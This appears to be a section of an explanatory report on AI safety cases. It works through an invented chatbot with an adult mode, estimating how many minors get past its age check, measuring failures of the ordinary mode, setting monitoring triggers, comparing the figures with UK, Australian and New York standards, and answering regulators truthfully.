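The best remedy for confirmation bias is to have someone other than the author try to prove the case wrong. The reviewers of DeepMind's case followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to use. They wrote three structured arguments against the original, called counter-cases, and they recommend that reviewers list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list. Outside review is compatible with Haddon-Cave's wish to have companies write their own cases. The company should write the case because it knows the system and has to act on the findings, and outsiders should try to refute it.

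One round of the DeepMind review took about four months of one person's work, which is slow for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. Outsiders can't predict every failure, so the company also needs to monitor the system and compare what happens with the predictions in its safety case.

### A case for a chatbot with an adult mode

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with an adult mode that writes erotica and generates pornographic images. A million minors aged 13 to 17 use the chatbot, and all of them take its age check. The check estimates age from the user's face, and anyone estimated to be under the challenge age of 25 must then pass a document check. Those who fail get an ordinary mode that is supposed to refuse sexual requests. All the figures in this example are invented. The company first drafts its claim as "minors cannot reach adult content".

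The company tests the age check on 2,000 minors of known age, 400 at each age, and 40 of them (2%) pass as adults. If that rate holds for all its underage users, 20,000 of them will reach adult mode. Because the trial is small, the company should also report the 95% upper bound, which is about 2.6%, or 26,000 minors.

The other 980,000 minors use the ordinary mode. They each hold 50 conversations a month, or 49 million in total. Testers hold 30,000 conversations in this mode, including many attempts to obtain sexual content, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so there could still be up to 4,900 failures a month.

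The first draft of the claim is therefore false, and the company should concentrate on the age check. If the 20,000 minors in adult mode are as active as the others, they hold a million conversations there every month. Even if only one in five of those includes adult content, that is 200,000 conversations, about 40 times the most that the ordinary mode's test allows. Reducing the share of minors who pass the age check from 2% to 1.9% would do more good than eliminating every failure in the ordinary mode.

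The company then asks outside reviewers to attack the case, and they raise three doubts.

The reviewers first object that the trial had equal numbers at each age, although older teenagers pass more easily. In the trial, 6% of the 17-year-olds passed, 2.5% of the 16-year-olds, 1% of the 15-year-olds, 0.5% of the 14-year-olds and none of the 13-year-olds. If 40% of the chatbot's real users under 18 are 17, 30% are 16 and 10% are each younger age, the overall rate is 3.3%. The company can't refute this because it doesn't know its users' true ages, so it publishes the rate for each age and states that the 2% figure is based on equal numbers at each age.

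Circumvention is harder to measure. In a separate trial, people try to trick the check, for example with a parent's face or a borrowed passport, and a quarter of attempts succeed. A survey suggests that 4% of the 980,000 minors who fail the check would try a trick once. If a quarter of them succeed, another 9,800 minors get through, for a total of 29,800, or about 3% of the million. The survey is the weakest evidence in the case, since teenagers may not admit to cheating and many would try more than once.

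The last doubt is whether the testers' conversations resemble those of real teenagers. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for estimating how much such a doubt matters:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the probability that the argument is right, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the reviewers are 90% sure that the test was realistic. They take 1 in 10,000 as the failure rate if it was and 1 in 1,000 if it wasn't. The combined rate is 1.9 in 10,000, or about 9,300 failures a month instead of 4,900. The 90% is only a judgement, but the calculation shows that more realistic tests would be worth more to the company than another 30,000 of the same kind.

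### Monitoring and review

The company can keep testing the case after release. Each month, it checks a random sample of 100,000 conversations from the ordinary mode. An automatic grader looks for failures, and people confirm what it finds. If the failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the sample would contain ten failures on average. The company decides in advance to reopen the case if it finds five or more. With a perfect grader, this rule would detect a system that fails once in 10,000 conversations 97% of the time. For a system that fails once in 100,000, it would give a false alarm in 0.4% of months.

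In adult mode, a second model flags accounts that seem to belong to minors. Suppose it flags 60% of the 29,800 minors within a month, or about 17,900, but also 1% of the 10 million adults, or 100,000. Only about 15% of the flagged accounts then belong to minors. Closing all of them would shut out far more adults than minors, so the company should ask for another age check instead. The model would still miss about 11,900 minors.

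The company reopens its case if any of the following happens:

- the monthly sample contains five or more failures;
- more than 3% of minors pass as adults when it repeats the trial, which it does every three months;
- someone finds a trick that works in more than a quarter of attempts;
- it changes the model, the age check or the adult mode's features;
- it learns that a minor has come to serious harm;
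- six months have passed since the last full review.

A trigger is of little use unless it leads to action. This company stops admitting new users to adult mode until it finishes the review, which also gives it a commercial reason to finish quickly.

The company can now replace "minors cannot reach adult content" with a claim that its evidence supports:

> We tested the current version with equal numbers of minors at each age from 13 to 17, and 2% passed the age check as adults (95% upper bound 2.6%). We estimate that about 3% of the minors who use the service can reach adult mode, including by known tricks. If our test conversations are representative, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations in accounts we treat as under 18 contain adult content. We monitor both risks and stop admitting new users to adult mode while we review any breach of our published limits.

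This is a much less attractive advertisement than the first draft. But outsiders could check the claim by repeating the trial, and a single minor getting in no longer makes it false.

### The case under three standards

Britain's duty to use highly effective age checks applies to this chatbot because its adult mode generates pornographic images. The company uses two methods that Ofcom lists, has measured their accuracy, and can show that it monitors the system. Its case is weakest on robustness, because a child might reasonably try using a parent's face to pass the check. The company also needs to compare error rates between demographic groups, and 400 minors at each age may be too few for that. It has a respectable argument on accuracy, but it can't know whether Ofcom would accept 2%, and it should deal with the tricks children might use before relying on the case.

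Australia's duty to take reasonable steps covers only social media accounts, but it is a useful comparison. Under such a duty, the company could be in breach despite its 2% error rate if it failed to use a cheap, stronger liveness test that would stop most of the tricks. It would also have to run a new trial to measure how many children under 16 pass as 16, because its first trial measured how many minors pass as 18.

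New York's limits provide the clearest test, although they apply to addictive feeds, not chatbots. The table compares these limits with the trial's results.

| Age | Passed as adults, out of 400 | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | New York's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 14 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 15 | 4 | 1% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 16 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 8% |
| 17 | 24 | 6% | 8.3% | 15% |

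Every measured rate is within the limit. For 15-year-olds, though, the upper bound is slightly above it, so the company can't yet be 95% confident that the true rate complies. Testing 800 of them with the same 1% result would bring the bound down to 1.8%. The method falls much further short on circumvention, detecting only 75% of attempts when New York requires at least 98%. The chatbot would fail for that reason, even though its ordinary error rates are good.

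### Answering a yes-or-no question

A regulator might ask the company whether minors can reach adult content on its service. The truthful answer is yes. It would be wrong to answer no because the test conversations were clean or because the check stops most minors, and a false assurance could cause more legal trouble than the error rate itself. The company should answer the question first and then explain:

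> Yes, some can. We estimate that about 30,000 of the 1 million minors who use our chatbot can get into adult mode, including about 10,000 who would use tricks such as showing a parent's face. The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it relies on a survey. Minors in the ordinary mode may also see adult content, in up to 4,900 conversations a month if our tests are representative. We can send you the trials, the outside review and our monthly monitoring results.

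Other questions sound similar but need different answers. If the regulator asks whether the company checks users' ages, the company can say yes. If the regulator asks whether it can guarantee that no minor will get in, the company should say no and add that only closing adult mode to everyone would guarantee that. If the regulator asks whether the age check would meet New York's standard, the company should also say no and explain that the check fails the standard's requirement on circumvention.

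If the law sets no numerical limit, the hardest question for a company to answer is whether its system complies. The company can say that it believes the system does and explain why, but it should make clear that this answer is a judgement about the law as well as a report of its test results. It should then ask the regulator what error rate would be too high. If the regulator gives a number, the company can test against it. If the regulator declines, the company should record the question and the reply, which would help show later that it had tried to find out what the law required.
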